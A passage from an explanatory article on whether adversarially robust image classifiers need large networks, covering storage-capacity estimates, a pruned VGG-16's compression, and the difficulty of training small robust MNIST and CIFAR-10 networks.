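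These figures depend heavily on the training and on what counts as stored. In some of Tan and colleagues' runs, the estimate for the largest dataset was zero because the adapter had not learned any one sequence well enough to count, although it had learned the overall statistics of the data. Tan and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower bounds on capacity.

These measurements suggest that 32 bits per parameter is a poor estimate of what training stores in a classifier. They don't show how many bits robustness needs, because they measure how much random data a language model can store, whereas a classifier can exploit patterns in its task. Compression gives more relevant evidence. The VGG-16 that keeps 5% of its weights, at 8 bits each, takes up 0.69 bits per original weight, including the record of which weights remain. That is less than any of the three capacity figures above,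 yet the network retains over 90% of the original's accuracy under attack.

### Large networks as an aid to training

Training can fail to find small robust networks even when they exist. Ye and colleagues tried seven ways of setting the starting weights of their smallest MNIST network, with ten runs each. Nearly all the runs got stuck at the same 11.35% accuracy, and the rest were still far less accurate than the pruned network. Starting from the initial weights of a larger network did not help at this size either. They suggest that the extra weights in a large network help training get past the points where it would otherwise get stuck, after which many are no longer needed.

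*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) hints that robust training relies on few weights. In a vision transformer, 5% of the parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient during adversarial training. The other 95% can't necessarily be removed, since a weight that barely changes may still be essential.

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, then, these networks seem to need most of their size to find a robust classifier during training, not to represent it. This has not been shown at the highest levels of robustness. The pruned CIFAR-10 networks are about 50% accurate under AutoAttack, while the much larger 2024 record holder reaches 73.7%. Much of that difference comes from better training and more data, and these experiments don't show how small a network could be and still match the record holder's robustness. On ImageNet, heavy pruning has so far failed to preserve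 even the moderate robustness of ResNet-50.
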